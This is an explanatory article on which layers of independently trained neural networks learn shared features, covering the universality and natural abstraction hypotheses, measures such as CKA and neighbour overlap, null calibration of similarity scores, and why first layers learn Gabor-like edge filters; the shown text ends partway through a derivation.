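# Which Layers of Independently Trained Neural Networks Learn the Same Features

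## Layers, shared features and the natural abstraction hypothesis

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of steps called layers. Programmers choose how many layers to use and what kind, and training sets the numbers inside them, which determine what the network detects in its input. Two networks trained separately often learn to detect many of the same things, but how much they share depends on the layer. The first layers of image networks almost always contain detectors for edges and colours, while later layers vary more with the task. Some AI safety researchers are interested in this pattern because it bears on whether different minds in the same world arrive at the same concepts.

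### Layers, filters and representations

A colour photograph of a dog, 32 pixels wide and 32 high, enters a neural network as 3,072 numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the first layer consists of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, for instance 5 by 5 for each of the three colours, or 75 weights in all. The network lays the filter over one patch of the photograph, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, adds up the products and a constant, and usually replaces a negative total with zero. The result is called an activation. If the weights on the filter's left side are positive and those on its right side equally negative, the activation is large where pale fur on the left meets a dark background on the right. Over a blank wall, the two halves cancel and the activation is close to zero.

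The filter then moves along by one pixel and the calculation repeats. A 5-by-5 filter fits into 28 positions across the photograph and 28 down it, so it produces 784 activations, which form a map of where its pattern occurs. Six such filters produce six maps, or 4,704 activations, which together are the layer's representation of the dog photograph. The second layer treats these activations much as the first layer treated the pixels, so its filters respond to arrangements of edges. The Stanford course notes *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describe the whole network as one function from raw pixels to a score for each class of object.

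A feature is more specific than a representation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as a single number computed from the input, and calls it meaningful when the number tracks a property that a person could put into words, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. Often one neuron (here, one filter's output) carries one feature. But InceptionV1, the image classifier the paper studies most closely, also has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have nothing obvious in common. The paper therefore treats features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of a layer's neurons, of which a single neuron is the simplest case.

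A neuron's position in a layer has no shared meaning across independently trained networks, so comparisons can't simply match neurons by position. The twelfth neuron in one network may track vertical edges while the twelfth in another tracks green, even if both networks contain both detectors.

### What independent training leaves in common

Training begins with random weights, and the random starting point of a run is called its seed. At each of many steps, the network processes some examples, a formula scores its errors, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower the score. This score is called the training objective. It usually measures classification error for an image classifier and error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) for a language model.

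Two networks count as independently trained if each starts from its own random weights and neither learns from the other. This condition is weak, because two networks that differ only in their random seed still share their architecture (the number and kind of layers and the connections between them), their width (the number of filters or neurons in each layer), their data and their objective. Researchers can vary any of these. One network might be twice as wide as the other. One might learn from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled by object, and the other from Places365, which is labelled by scene. One might learn to name the object in a picture while the other learns only to recognise that two crops come from the same picture.

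Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) explains why similarity between two models is stronger evidence when their training differed more. If two models trained on the same data develop similar representations, both may have picked up the quirks of that data. Similarity between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that the similarity comes from the world behind the data, and similarity between a model trained on images and one trained on text is better evidence still.

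Even that last pair has a good deal in common. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2026, lists what separate learners tend to share. They learn about the same physical world, in which objects persist and causes have effects, and at a similar scale, since human descriptions of the world centre on things of about a metre, a second and a kilogram. Similar sensors also lead to similar concepts, and a learner that relies on sonar would form some different ones from a learner that relies on vision. The data has a common source too, because people took the photographs and wrote the sentences. Finally, learners are under pressure to compress. An atom-by-atom description of an apple has about 10²⁵ degrees of freedom, but a handful of variables such as position and momentum is often enough to predict what the apple will do, so any learner with limited computing power gains from finding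 them. A resemblance between two networks could come from any of these sources, and comparing networks that differ only in their random seed cannot show which.

### Two hypotheses about shared features

Olah and colleagues define the universality hypothesis as the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, for example, detectors for wheels and windows feed a detector for cars. Olah and colleagues present the hypothesis as deliberately speculative. They treat it as accepted that the first layers of vision models learn Gabor filters (localised striped patterns that respond to an edge or grating of one orientation and width), and ask why later layers should not also resemble each other across models.

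Correlated activations are not enough to establish universality. A detector for fur texture and a detector for whole dog bodies would respond to many of the same photographs, so their activations would correlate strongly even though they are different features. Researchers would have to characterise a feature properly, find it in many models, and then find the same pattern of weights joining it to neighbouring features. Olah and colleagues suspected that the universality hypothesis was true, but left open whether the simple visual features they had seen recur were the rule or the exception. If features recur everywhere, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of them; otherwise, each important model would need its own study.

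John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want), arrived at the natural abstraction hypothesis differently, by thinking about the physical world. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) makes three claims. The first is that, for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than the system itself. When balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, chaos soon wipes out all usable information about where each one is, and only their total energy, their number and the volume of the box remain predictable. A gear contains an enormous number of vibrating atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends on its angle of rotation. The second claim is that people use these small summaries as concepts in everyday thought, and the third is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately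 the same ones.

*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's programme, points out that the hypothesis requires the concepts minds actually use to be roughly discrete. Suppose one mind tracks a gear's speed and its temperature, while another tracks only a fixed mixture of the two numbers. Varying the proportions of the mixture gives a continuum of possible concepts, each keeping slightly different information. The hypothesis requires that minds do not scatter along this continuum. It does not require every mind to have every concept. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but would pick it up from very few examples.

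The natural abstraction hypothesis also concerns a system's internal structure, not just its behaviour. In the comments under the 2021 post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a reader asked whether one could test the hypothesis by checking that different systems make the same predictions. The reply was no, because systems can behave identically while using very different internal structures.

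Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but each explains the connection between them with a hidden variable of their own, a latent. The theorem says when Alice can be certain that her latent, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob happens to use. Two conditions must hold. The first is mediation: given Λ, the two observations are independent of each other, so that

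P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

The second is redundancy, which means that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0,

where H is entropy, the uncertainty that remains. Temperature is the standard example. If X₁ and X₂ are the molecular states of two distant portions of a gas at equilibrium, each portion reveals the temperature, and once Alice has the temperature, the molecules in one portion tell her nothing more about the other.

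The proof uses the requirement that Bob's latent also mediates between X₁ and X₂. Everything X₁ and X₂ have in common therefore passes through his latent, and by redundancy that includes Λ. In the other direction, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's guarantee must cover both choices, so Λ has to be recoverable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. The result still holds under small errors in the conditions. It identifies the concepts that would translate between two minds if both modelled the world in this way. Measurements are needed to determine whether a particular trained network contains such a latent, and in which of its layers.

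Whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is true matters to people who want AI systems to share human concepts. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth pointed out that people care about things like trees and windows and very little about fluctuations in quantum fields. A goal for an AI system therefore has to refer to things like trees and windows, and it is far easier to specify if the system already represents them. Wentworth also gave a reason to expect shared concepts, at least among humans. A million-bit image can take 2^1,000,000 values, and a rule for "apple" must classify each one, so learning the rule by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 examples. Babies need only one or two, so they must already have a strong expectation about which groupings are worth a word. Natural abstractions would explain where that expectation comes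 from.

According to *Natural Abstractions*, if the hypothesis holds, researchers who look inside a network would find simple representations of many things that people recognise, which would be useful even if human values themselves are not natural concepts. If it fails, more effort might have to go into making AI systems use human concepts. Critics doubt the strong version, and *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a weaker one in which only learners under similar pressures form the same concepts.

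### Depth and level of abstraction

The universality hypothesis covers all features, including edge detectors, while the natural abstraction hypothesis is about high-level objects of human thought, such as trees and cars. To tell which hypothesis a given similarity supports, we need to know what the shared features represent, which we can't determine from the layer number alone.

Depth is a layer's position in the network. Since networks differ in length, researchers often compare layers by relative depth, so that layer 6 of 12 and layer 24 of 48 both have a relative depth of one half. A feature's level of abstraction depends on what it represents. An edge at a particular spot is at a low level, a snout is higher and "dog" is higher still, because each step discards detail, such as pose and lighting. Things outside neural networks also have levels of abstraction. One can describe a computer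 chip by the movements of its electrons, by the voltages at various points, or as an idealised logical circuit, and each description leaves out most of the detail in the one before.

The layers of a network correspond only loosely to levels of abstraction, even in image classifiers. Standard accounts of deep learning discuss the two together. The textbook chapter *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* describes models whose many layers learn "representations of data with multiple levels of abstraction", which could be read as one level per layer. That is roughly right for an image classifier, because the input is pixels and the training objective acts on the last layer, which outputs the name of a class, so the features have to become more abstract in between. In InceptionV1, detectors for eyes, snouts and fur come before the dog-head detector that uses them. But one of InceptionV1's layers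 contains both crude head detectors and simple colour detectors. Olah and colleagues also describe a layer with a neuron devoted to cars, where the next layer still represents cars but spreads the feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs.

In a language model, features don't keep getting more abstract with depth, because the model starts from tokens and must end with them. Given "She took the dog to the vet because it was", the model has to assign a probability to every token that could follow. Its middle layers may represent the animal being unwell, a fairly abstract fact that would be the same in French. At the output, though, "ill" and "sick" need separate probabilities, because the objective scores the model on the exact token that came next. The last layer therefore deals with particular words, unlike the last layer of an image classifier, which deals with kinds of things.

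So agreement between two networks' late layers means something different for classifiers than for language models. Matching an image model with a language model at the same relative depth may compare object categories with choices of wording. Quanta Magazine lists the choice of layers among the decisions that can change the result of a comparison. Measurements are made layer by layer, but both hypotheses are about features, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is specifically about high-level features. The question is therefore at which level of abstraction independently trained models agree.

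## How the similarity of two layers is measured

To compare a layer of one network with a layer of another, researchers feed both networks the same N inputs and record the layers' activations. This gives two tables, X and Y, each with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. A given row describes the same input in both tables, but the columns don't correspond, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If the layers have different widths, the columns can't be paired one to one.

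So any useful measure has to ignore some differences between X and Y. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) classifies measures by the transformations they ignore, such as reordering the neurons or rotating the whole representation. A measure that ignores too few transformations will miss cases where two networks learned the same features in a different arrangement, while one that ignores too many will rate layers as similar even when they learned different features.

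### From matching neurons to linear maps

Permutation matching, the strictest approach, reorders the columns of Y to fit X as closely as possible and ignores only their order. A layer of 64 neurons has more than 10⁸⁹ possible orders, but *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) recasts the search as a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly without trying every order. For layers of unequal width, *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) uses a softer version that can divide one neuron's match among several neurons.

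Permutation matching fails when two networks hold the same features in different mixtures. Suppose one network has a neuron for vertical edges and another for green, with activations a and b, while the second network's two neurons carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Both layers contain the same information, yet no reordering makes the columns agree. Procrustes similarity allows for this by rotating or reflecting Y before comparing it with X. It looks for the rotation or reflection Q that minimises

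‖X − YQ‖,

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Rotations and reflections leave every distance between inputs unchanged. If we picture each input as a point in space, Procrustes similarity compares the shapes of two clouds of points.

Linear regression is more permissive still. It predicts each neuron in X from a weighted sum of the neurons in Y, with no restriction on the weights, and reports the share of the variation in X that the prediction captures:

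R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖².

The weights in B can stretch some directions and discard others, so regression measures only whether a linear map can recover X from Y, regardless of the shape of the cloud. The result can change if X and Y are swapped. A layer that encodes colour and shape can predict one that encodes only colour, but not the reverse. Kapoor and colleagues average the scores from both directions of prediction.

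Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two layers symmetrically. It finds the weighted sum of X's neurons and the weighted sum of Y's neurons that correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. An invertible linear change to either layer does not affect this average. This property has some appeal because the next layer could undo such a change through its own weights and produce the same output.

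Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, showed that a measure that ignores all invertible linear changes can be useless. If two layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and their activations are not degenerate, any such measure gives both the same score against any third layer. For example, with 1,000 photographs and 4,096 neurons, a linear map has enough free weights to reproduce any target. They also argued that the sizes of different directions matter. The directions that vary most are similar across networks trained from different seeds, so distances between inputs are also similar, but CCA ignores this similarity. They recommended ignoring rotations, reflections and overall scale, but no other linear changes.

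Running several of these measures on the same pair of layers shows how the layers match. Kapoor and colleagues found that regression scored only slightly higher than Procrustes in image networks trained from different seeds, so the networks' representations differed mostly by rotation and reflection. To test whether individual neurons also matched, they randomly rotated one network's representation and repeated the permutation matching. The rotation would not change the score if the match did not depend on individual neurons. In ResNet-18, a convolutional network, the best score of any layer fell from 0.72 to 0.58, so the networks had some individual neurons in common as well as an overall shape. In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, the score barely changed.

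The raw error left after fitting is hard to compare across networks, because some have much larger activations than others. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) therefore divides the error by the greatest distance between any two inputs' representations.

### Comparing the relations between inputs

Another approach compares layers without matching their neurons. For each layer, researchers measure how similar its responses are for every pair of inputs, and then compare the two resulting tables of similarities. With N inputs, both tables are N by N, even if the layers have different widths.

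Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works this way. Its linear version starts by subtracting each neuron's average activation, so that every column of X and Y has mean zero. The dot products between rows then form two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, in which a large positive entry means that the network represents two inputs alike. CKA multiplies corresponding entries of the two tables, adds up the products and divides by the sizes of the tables. An equivalent formula uses the neurons directly:

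CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) points out that CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is treated as a long list of numbers. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and does not change with rotations, reflections or overall scale. Large distances influence it heavily, so it can be high mainly because both networks separate the same few categories.

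Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap keeps much less information. For each input i, it lists the k other inputs closest to i in X, written N_X(i), and the k closest in Y, written N_Y(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

overlap(X, Y) = (1/N) · Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

The score depends only on which neighbours are in the lists, so changing a representation does not affect the score if the lists stay the same, even if every distance changes.

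To see the difference, suppose two networks each have a layer with one neuron, and five photographs produce the activations below. With k = 2, each photograph has two nearest neighbours in each network.

| Photograph | Activation in A | Activation in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 1 |
| Cat | 1 | 1 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 1 |
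| Horse | 3 | 5 | cat, dog | cart, lorry | 0 |
| Cart | 7 | 6 | lorry, horse | horse, lorry | 1 |
| Lorry | 9 | 8 | cart, horse | cart, horse | 1 |

The networks differ only on the horse, which A places among the animals and B among the vehicles, so the overlap is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8.

CKA first subtracts the mean from each column of activations, which is 4 for both. This leaves (−4, −3, −1, 3, 5) for A and (−4, −3, 1, 2, 4) for B. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 50, and the sums of squares are 60 and 46. With one neuron per layer, CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons, which here is 50²/(60 × 46), or about 0.91.

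Suppose A's activations for the cart and the lorry were each 90 higher. Every list of neighbours in A would stay the same, so the overlap between the old and new versions of A would be 1. But their CKA would be only 0.90, because the vehicles would be much further from the animals.

Information imbalance also uses neighbours, but its score from X to Y can differ from its score from Y to X. It takes each input's nearest neighbour in X and finds that neighbour's rank by distance from the input in Y. The average rank, multiplied by 2/N, is close to 0 if nearness in X predicts nearness in Y, and close to 1 if it does not predict it at all. Comparing the scores in both directions can show that one layer contains most of the information in another, plus information the other lacks.

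Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers take the early layers of network A, attach the later layers of network B, and train only a small connecting layer between them, often a linear one. If the combined network performs nearly as well as B, A's representation contains the information B's later layers need, in a form that a simple map can translate. The connecting layer has to stay simple because a complex one could compute features missing from A's representation. Klabunde and colleagues note that networks with seemingly similar representations can still produce different outputs, so stitching adds a measure of performance that the scores above can't provide.

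### What unrelated layers would score

An overlap of 0.8 sounds high, but with five inputs and k = 2 even unrelated networks share many neighbours. To find out how many, take one photograph and its k nearest neighbours in X. If Y is unrelated to X, its list of neighbours is a random choice of k from the other N − 1 photographs, so each of X's neighbours appears on it with probability k/(N − 1). The expected number in common is k · k/(N − 1), and dividing by k gives the chance level of the overlap:

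k/(N − 1).

In the example, the chance level is 2/4 = 0.5. With k = 10 and N = 1,024, which are common settings in studies of large models, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. An overlap of 0.1 is then about ten times the chance level, although it looks low next to a CKA of 0.6. Because the chance level falls as N grows, scores from studies with different numbers of inputs can't be compared directly. This problem recurs with image and text models.

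The width of the layers doesn't appear in this formula, but it does affect CKA. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give CKA's average over all random pairings of the inputs as

√(PR_X · PR_Y) / (N − 1),

where PR, the participation ratio, is roughly the number of directions in which a representation varies appreciably. A single neuron has a PR of 1, so the chance level in the five-photograph example is 1/4. If two layers each varied in about 100 directions, 1,024 inputs would give a chance level of about 0.1, and 200 inputs would give 0.5. Beating random pairing is still a modest achievement, and for vision networks researchers often use untrained networks as an additional baseline.

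### Heatmaps and depth profiles

To compare two whole networks, researchers repeat the measurement for every pair of layers, one from each network. The language models Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B have 80 and 32 layers, so there are 2,560 pairs. Researchers arrange the scores in a grid, with one model's layers along each side, and colour each cell by its score. Wolfram and Schein (2025) call this grid an affinity matrix in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. Each of their scores is the neighbour overlap for k = 10 on 2,048 texts, computed from each layer's activations at the last token of each text.

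A bright diagonal means that layers at the same relative depth resemble each other more than layers at different depths. If the models have different numbers of layers, the grid is a rectangle and the diagonal has no exact definition, so Wolfram and Schein use a band of cells running from one corner to the opposite one. A large bright block means that many layers resemble each other, so a high score there does not identify a particular depth.

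One way to get a depth profile from the grid is to plot the highest score in each row against the relative depth of that row's layer in the first model. The column containing that score identifies the best-matching layer of the other model. Another way is to plot the scores along the diagonal. The two profiles differ if, for example, a layer halfway through one model best matches a layer three-quarters of the way through the other. The diagonal score would make that layer look unusual, even though it has a close counterpart at another depth.

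The choice of measure can also change how measured similarity varies with depth. Unrelated layers have the same expected neighbour overlap at every depth, but their expected CKA increases with the participation ratio. A peak in raw CKA could therefore appear only because activations vary in more directions at that depth.

### How width and depth inflate scores

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, studied how much of the reported similarity between models comes from such effects. Under this hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. Part of the evidence was that larger models scored higher on similarity. But larger models also tend to have more and wider layers,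 and Gröger and colleagues showed that extra layers and extra width each raise scores without any increase in real similarity.

Consider width first. Take one neuron from each of two unrelated networks. Over a finite set of inputs their activations will covary a little by accident, and if each neuron has a variance of 1, the squared covariance averages 1/(N − 1). CKA's numerator adds up these squares over all pairs of neurons, so positive and negative accidents can't cancel. For layers of d_X and d_Y neurons the expected total is

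d_X · d_Y / (N − 1).

CKA's baseline, the score expected for unrelated representations, grows roughly in proportion to the ratio of neurons to inputs. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, raw CKA between unrelated random representations approached 0.8 when this ratio was high, while neighbour overlap stayed below 0.1.

Width also exaggerates real similarity. Gröger and colleagues analysed two representations that share part of their signal, so their CKA over unlimited data would be below 1. With the number of inputs fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers widen, whatever the true value. This happens because any two different inputs have almost perpendicular representations in a very wide layer of this kind. The table of similarities between inputs then has large entries only where an input is compared with itself, so any two such tables look alike.

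Many studies report only the highest score in the grid, which depends partly on the number of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances to produce a high score by luck. Gröger and colleagues proved that chance can raise the expected maximum by at most an amount proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of pairs searched. They then simulated networks of 2 to 128 layers filled with random numbers, and the highest CKA rose with the number of layers even though the layers were unrelated.

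Their remedy, null calibration, estimates the chance level by shuffling. The procedure keeps X fixed, randomly reorders the rows of Y so that each photograph in X now faces the activations for some other photograph, and computes the score again. This destroys any real relationship but preserves the width of the layers and the spread of their activations. With 200 shuffles and the original score there are 201 scores, and the 191st from the bottom becomes the threshold τ. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

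(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if the original score s does not exceed τ. A raw CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, but 0.56 if τ is 0.1. Unrelated representations get a score above zero at most 5% of the time, provided the inputs are interchangeable. Inputs that come in groups, such as frames from the same video, need a more restricted shuffle.

If a study reports the highest score over all pairs of layers, the calibration must also take the maximum over all pairs. In each shuffle, the same reordering is applied to every layer of one model, the whole grid is recomputed, and its highest score is recorded. τ is then calculated from these maxima. In the simulations, scores were still inflated when each pair was calibrated separately before taking the maximum.

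### Which similarity survives

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original test of the Platonic hypothesis, using 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. They compared 204 combinations of a vision model and a language model and took the highest score across layers for each combination. For each measure, they calculated how strongly these scores correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

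| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(Unbiased CKA leaves out each input's similarity to itself and corrects for the number of inputs. The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models.)

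The tendency for similarity to increase with capability mostly disappeared for measures of global geometry, which depend on all the distances between inputs, but remained for neighbour overlap. The models still had some global similarity, since all 204 combinations scored above chance on both kinds of measure.

The distances between neighbours also did not match across models. Gröger and colleagues used a version of CKA that counts only very short distances, and its raw scores were close to 1, but calibration reduced them to about zero. The models placed the same images and captions near each other, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues found the same contrast between neighbour overlap and CKA when they compared video models with language models, although the overlap rose clearly only for the larger video models.

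From these results they proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that capable models converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is weaker than the Platonic claim, because two representations with the same geometry must have the same neighbours, but they can share neighbours and still have quite different geometry. Neighbour overlap may also be the more useful measure. In *To Align or Not To Align* (2026), it scored 0.82 as a predictor of how well pairs of models could be aligned to match Flickr images with text, compared with 0.45 for Procrustes similarity and 0.34 for linear CKA.

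Shi and colleagues accept the result for neighbours but dispute the one for global geometry because of how the maximum score is calibrated. Suppose a grid has only two cells, each comparing one pair of layers. The first pair has a CKA of 0.5 and a chance level of 0.1, and the second has a CKA of 0.4 and a chance level of 0.35. The highest real score is 0.5, from the first pair, but after shuffling the highest score is usually about 0.35, from the second. The calibration therefore compares the first pair's score with the second pair's chance level. If larger models contain layers with a higher chance level, their calibrated scores can fall even while their real similarity rises. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers.

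In tests on four families of language models, Shi and colleagues found that the threshold followed the highest chance level in the grid. Calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family, where raw CKA grew faster than the threshold. When they fixed the layers in advance, at mid depth or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question. Their evidence is also incomplete. The LLaMA-1 comparison includes only three model sizes, and its trend also reversed when they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, a result they had not predicted.

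The trend in neighbour overlap is also somewhat uncertain, because it depends on how researchers prepare the activations. The original Platonic study clipped extreme values before scaling each representation to the same length. Shi and colleagues found that, with this preparation, overlap at mid depth increased with model size in the BLOOMZ family of language models (a correlation of 0.84), but that it decreased without the clipping (a correlation of −0.92).

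## Why first layers learn edge and colour detectors

The first layer is the easiest to compare across networks. Its filters act directly on pixels, so the weight for the red value of the top-left pixel means the same thing in every network, and researchers can print each filter as a small picture. For networks trained on photographs, these pictures look much alike from one network to another. Many show a few angled stripes that fade out towards the border, and others show blobs of contrasting colour. The striped ones resemble Gabor functions, named after Dennis Gabor, who proposed a one-dimensional version in 1946.

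### The Gabor function

A Gabor function is a wave multiplied by a bell curve. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) gives a two-dimensional form, which with L for the wavelength is

G(x, y) = A · exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos((2π/L)(x cos θ + y sin θ) − φ).

Here x and y are distances in pixels from the filter's centre. The amplitude A scales all the weights. The bell curve has width σ, and the weights nearly vanish beyond about 3σ from the centre. The wavelength L is the distance from one bright stripe to the next, and 1/L is the spatial frequency. The orientation θ is the direction in which the stripes alternate, so θ = 0 gives vertical stripes. The phase φ shifts the stripes along this direction without moving the bell curve.

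The phase φ determines whether the filter detects edges or lines. For example, when A = 1, σ = 2, L = 8, θ = 0 and φ = π/2, the weight is −0.61 two pixels left of the centre, 0 at the centre and 0.61 two pixels to the right, so the filter responds where a dark area on the left meets a light one on the right. If φ is 0 instead, the weight is 1 at the centre and −0.14 four pixels to either side, so the filter responds to a light vertical line.

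A Gabor filter is a compromise that is fairly selective for both position and frequency. Without its bell curve, the filter would respond to stripes of the right width anywhere in its patch. If the bell curve were very narrow, the filter would respond to brightness at one spot, whatever the pattern around it.

### From the cat's visual cortex to AlexNet

Neuroscientists found edge detectors in animals long before anyone trained a deep network. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in a cat's visual cortex, but the cells did not respond to spots of light and dark. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that, after several hours on one cell, they inserted another slide with a black dot and the cell fired "like a machine gun", responding to the moving edge of the slide rather than the dot.

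Hubel and Wiesel described neurons they called simple cells. As *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative* summarises their criteria, a simple cell has separate excitatory and inhibitory regions, adds up the light falling on them roughly linearly, and responds little to diffuse light because these regions balance each other. A first-layer filter whose positive and negative halves cancel over a blank wall works much the same way. Gabor functions describe orientation-tuned simple cells well, according to *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding*, although the same part of the cortex contains cells with no preferred orientation.

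To explain why brains have edge detectors, the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that early vision removes redundancy. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so reporting each one separately repeats information. In 1996 two groups showed that algorithms based on related ideas could learn edge detectors from unlabelled photographs. Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, used sparse coding, which describes each image patch with as few active units as possible. The units became localised, oriented and selective for a band of frequencies, like simple cells. Bell and Sejnowski (1996) used independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. Some of the filters it learned also looked like Gabor functions.

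Classifiers learn similar filters, although neither algorithm was a classifier. AlexNet, a convolutional network trained in 2012 to name the objects in ImageNet photographs, has many Gabor-like filters in its first layer, though its training objective doesn't reward sparse or independent activations. *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) lists other places where researchers have found such filters, including the visual cortices of monkeys and mice, networks trained to predict the next frame of a video, and networks trained to find features that change slowly over time.

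### How consistent first layers are

Most of these comparisons rely on looking at pictures of filters. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, measured the resemblance instead. They first collected small patches from the training images and found their principal components. The first component is the pattern along which the patches vary most, and each later component is the pattern along which they vary most after removing the earlier ones. Patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours have 27 components. In photographs these components are roughly waves, and the patches vary much more along the slow waves than along the fast ones.

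The energy profile of a layer lists how sensitive its filters are to each component. For K filters w₁ to w_K and a component u_i, it is

e_i² = (1/K) · Σ_k (w_k · u_i)².

Chowers and Weiss scored the similarity of two first layers by the correlation between their profiles. The score does not depend on the order of the filters, their overall scale or any rotation that mixes them.

They trained VGG11 and ResNet-18, two convolutional networks with quite different architectures, on small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 classes (CIFAR-100) and on photographs of celebrities' faces (CelebA). The table gives the average correlations. All the columns are for VGG11 except the one that compares it with ResNet-18.

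| Dataset | Two seeds | VGG11 and ResNet-18 | True and random labels | Trained and untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.90 | −0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.91 | −0.04 |
| CelebA | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.96 | −0.18 |

Changing the width of the first layer made little difference either, with a correlation of 0.98 on all three datasets. The trained filters were most sensitive to intermediate frequencies, whereas untrained filters were about equally sensitive to all frequencies. So the similarity came from training, not from the architecture alone.

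The natural explanation is that these filters are good for recognising objects. Very high frequencies in a photograph are often noise, and very low ones often reflect the lighting, so a classifier would benefit from concentrating on the frequencies in between. Human vision is also most sensitive to intermediate frequencies.

Two of Chowers and Weiss's experiments count against this explanation. In one, they froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the layers above it. For deep versions of VGG on CIFAR-10, accuracy was almost the same as with a trained first layer, so a classifier doesn't need edge detectors in its first layer to do well. A first layer of 64 random filters, each with 27 weights, preserves most of the information in a patch, and the later layers can learn to recombine it.

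The other experiment used random labels, so the network could only memorise which image had which label. No set of filters should be especially good for recognising arbitrary groups of images, yet the energy profiles correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those learned from the true labels. Two networks can therefore have matching first layers even if one of them was trained on labels unrelated to what the images show.

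### A formula for the energy profile

To find out where the consistency comes from, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network with one layer of filters and no step that replaces negative totals with zero. Its output is the sum of the filters' responses, averaged over all positions in the image. In this network, gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, changes every filter by the same amount at each step, so they only needed to follow the average filter.

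Let a_i(t) be the average filter's sensitivity to component i after t steps, λ_i² the variance of the patches along that component, and η the size of each step. Leaving out constants that are the same for every component, each step changes the sensitivity as follows:

a_i(t) = a_i(t−1) + η · (b_i − λ_i² · a_i(t−1)).

The number b_i measures how far component i rises and falls with the label. It pushes the sensitivity away from zero, while the second term holds it back, most strongly for components with a large variance. If the sensitivity starts at zero, the steps add up to a geometric series:

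a_i(t) = b_i · (1 − (1 − ηλ_i²)^t) / λ_i².

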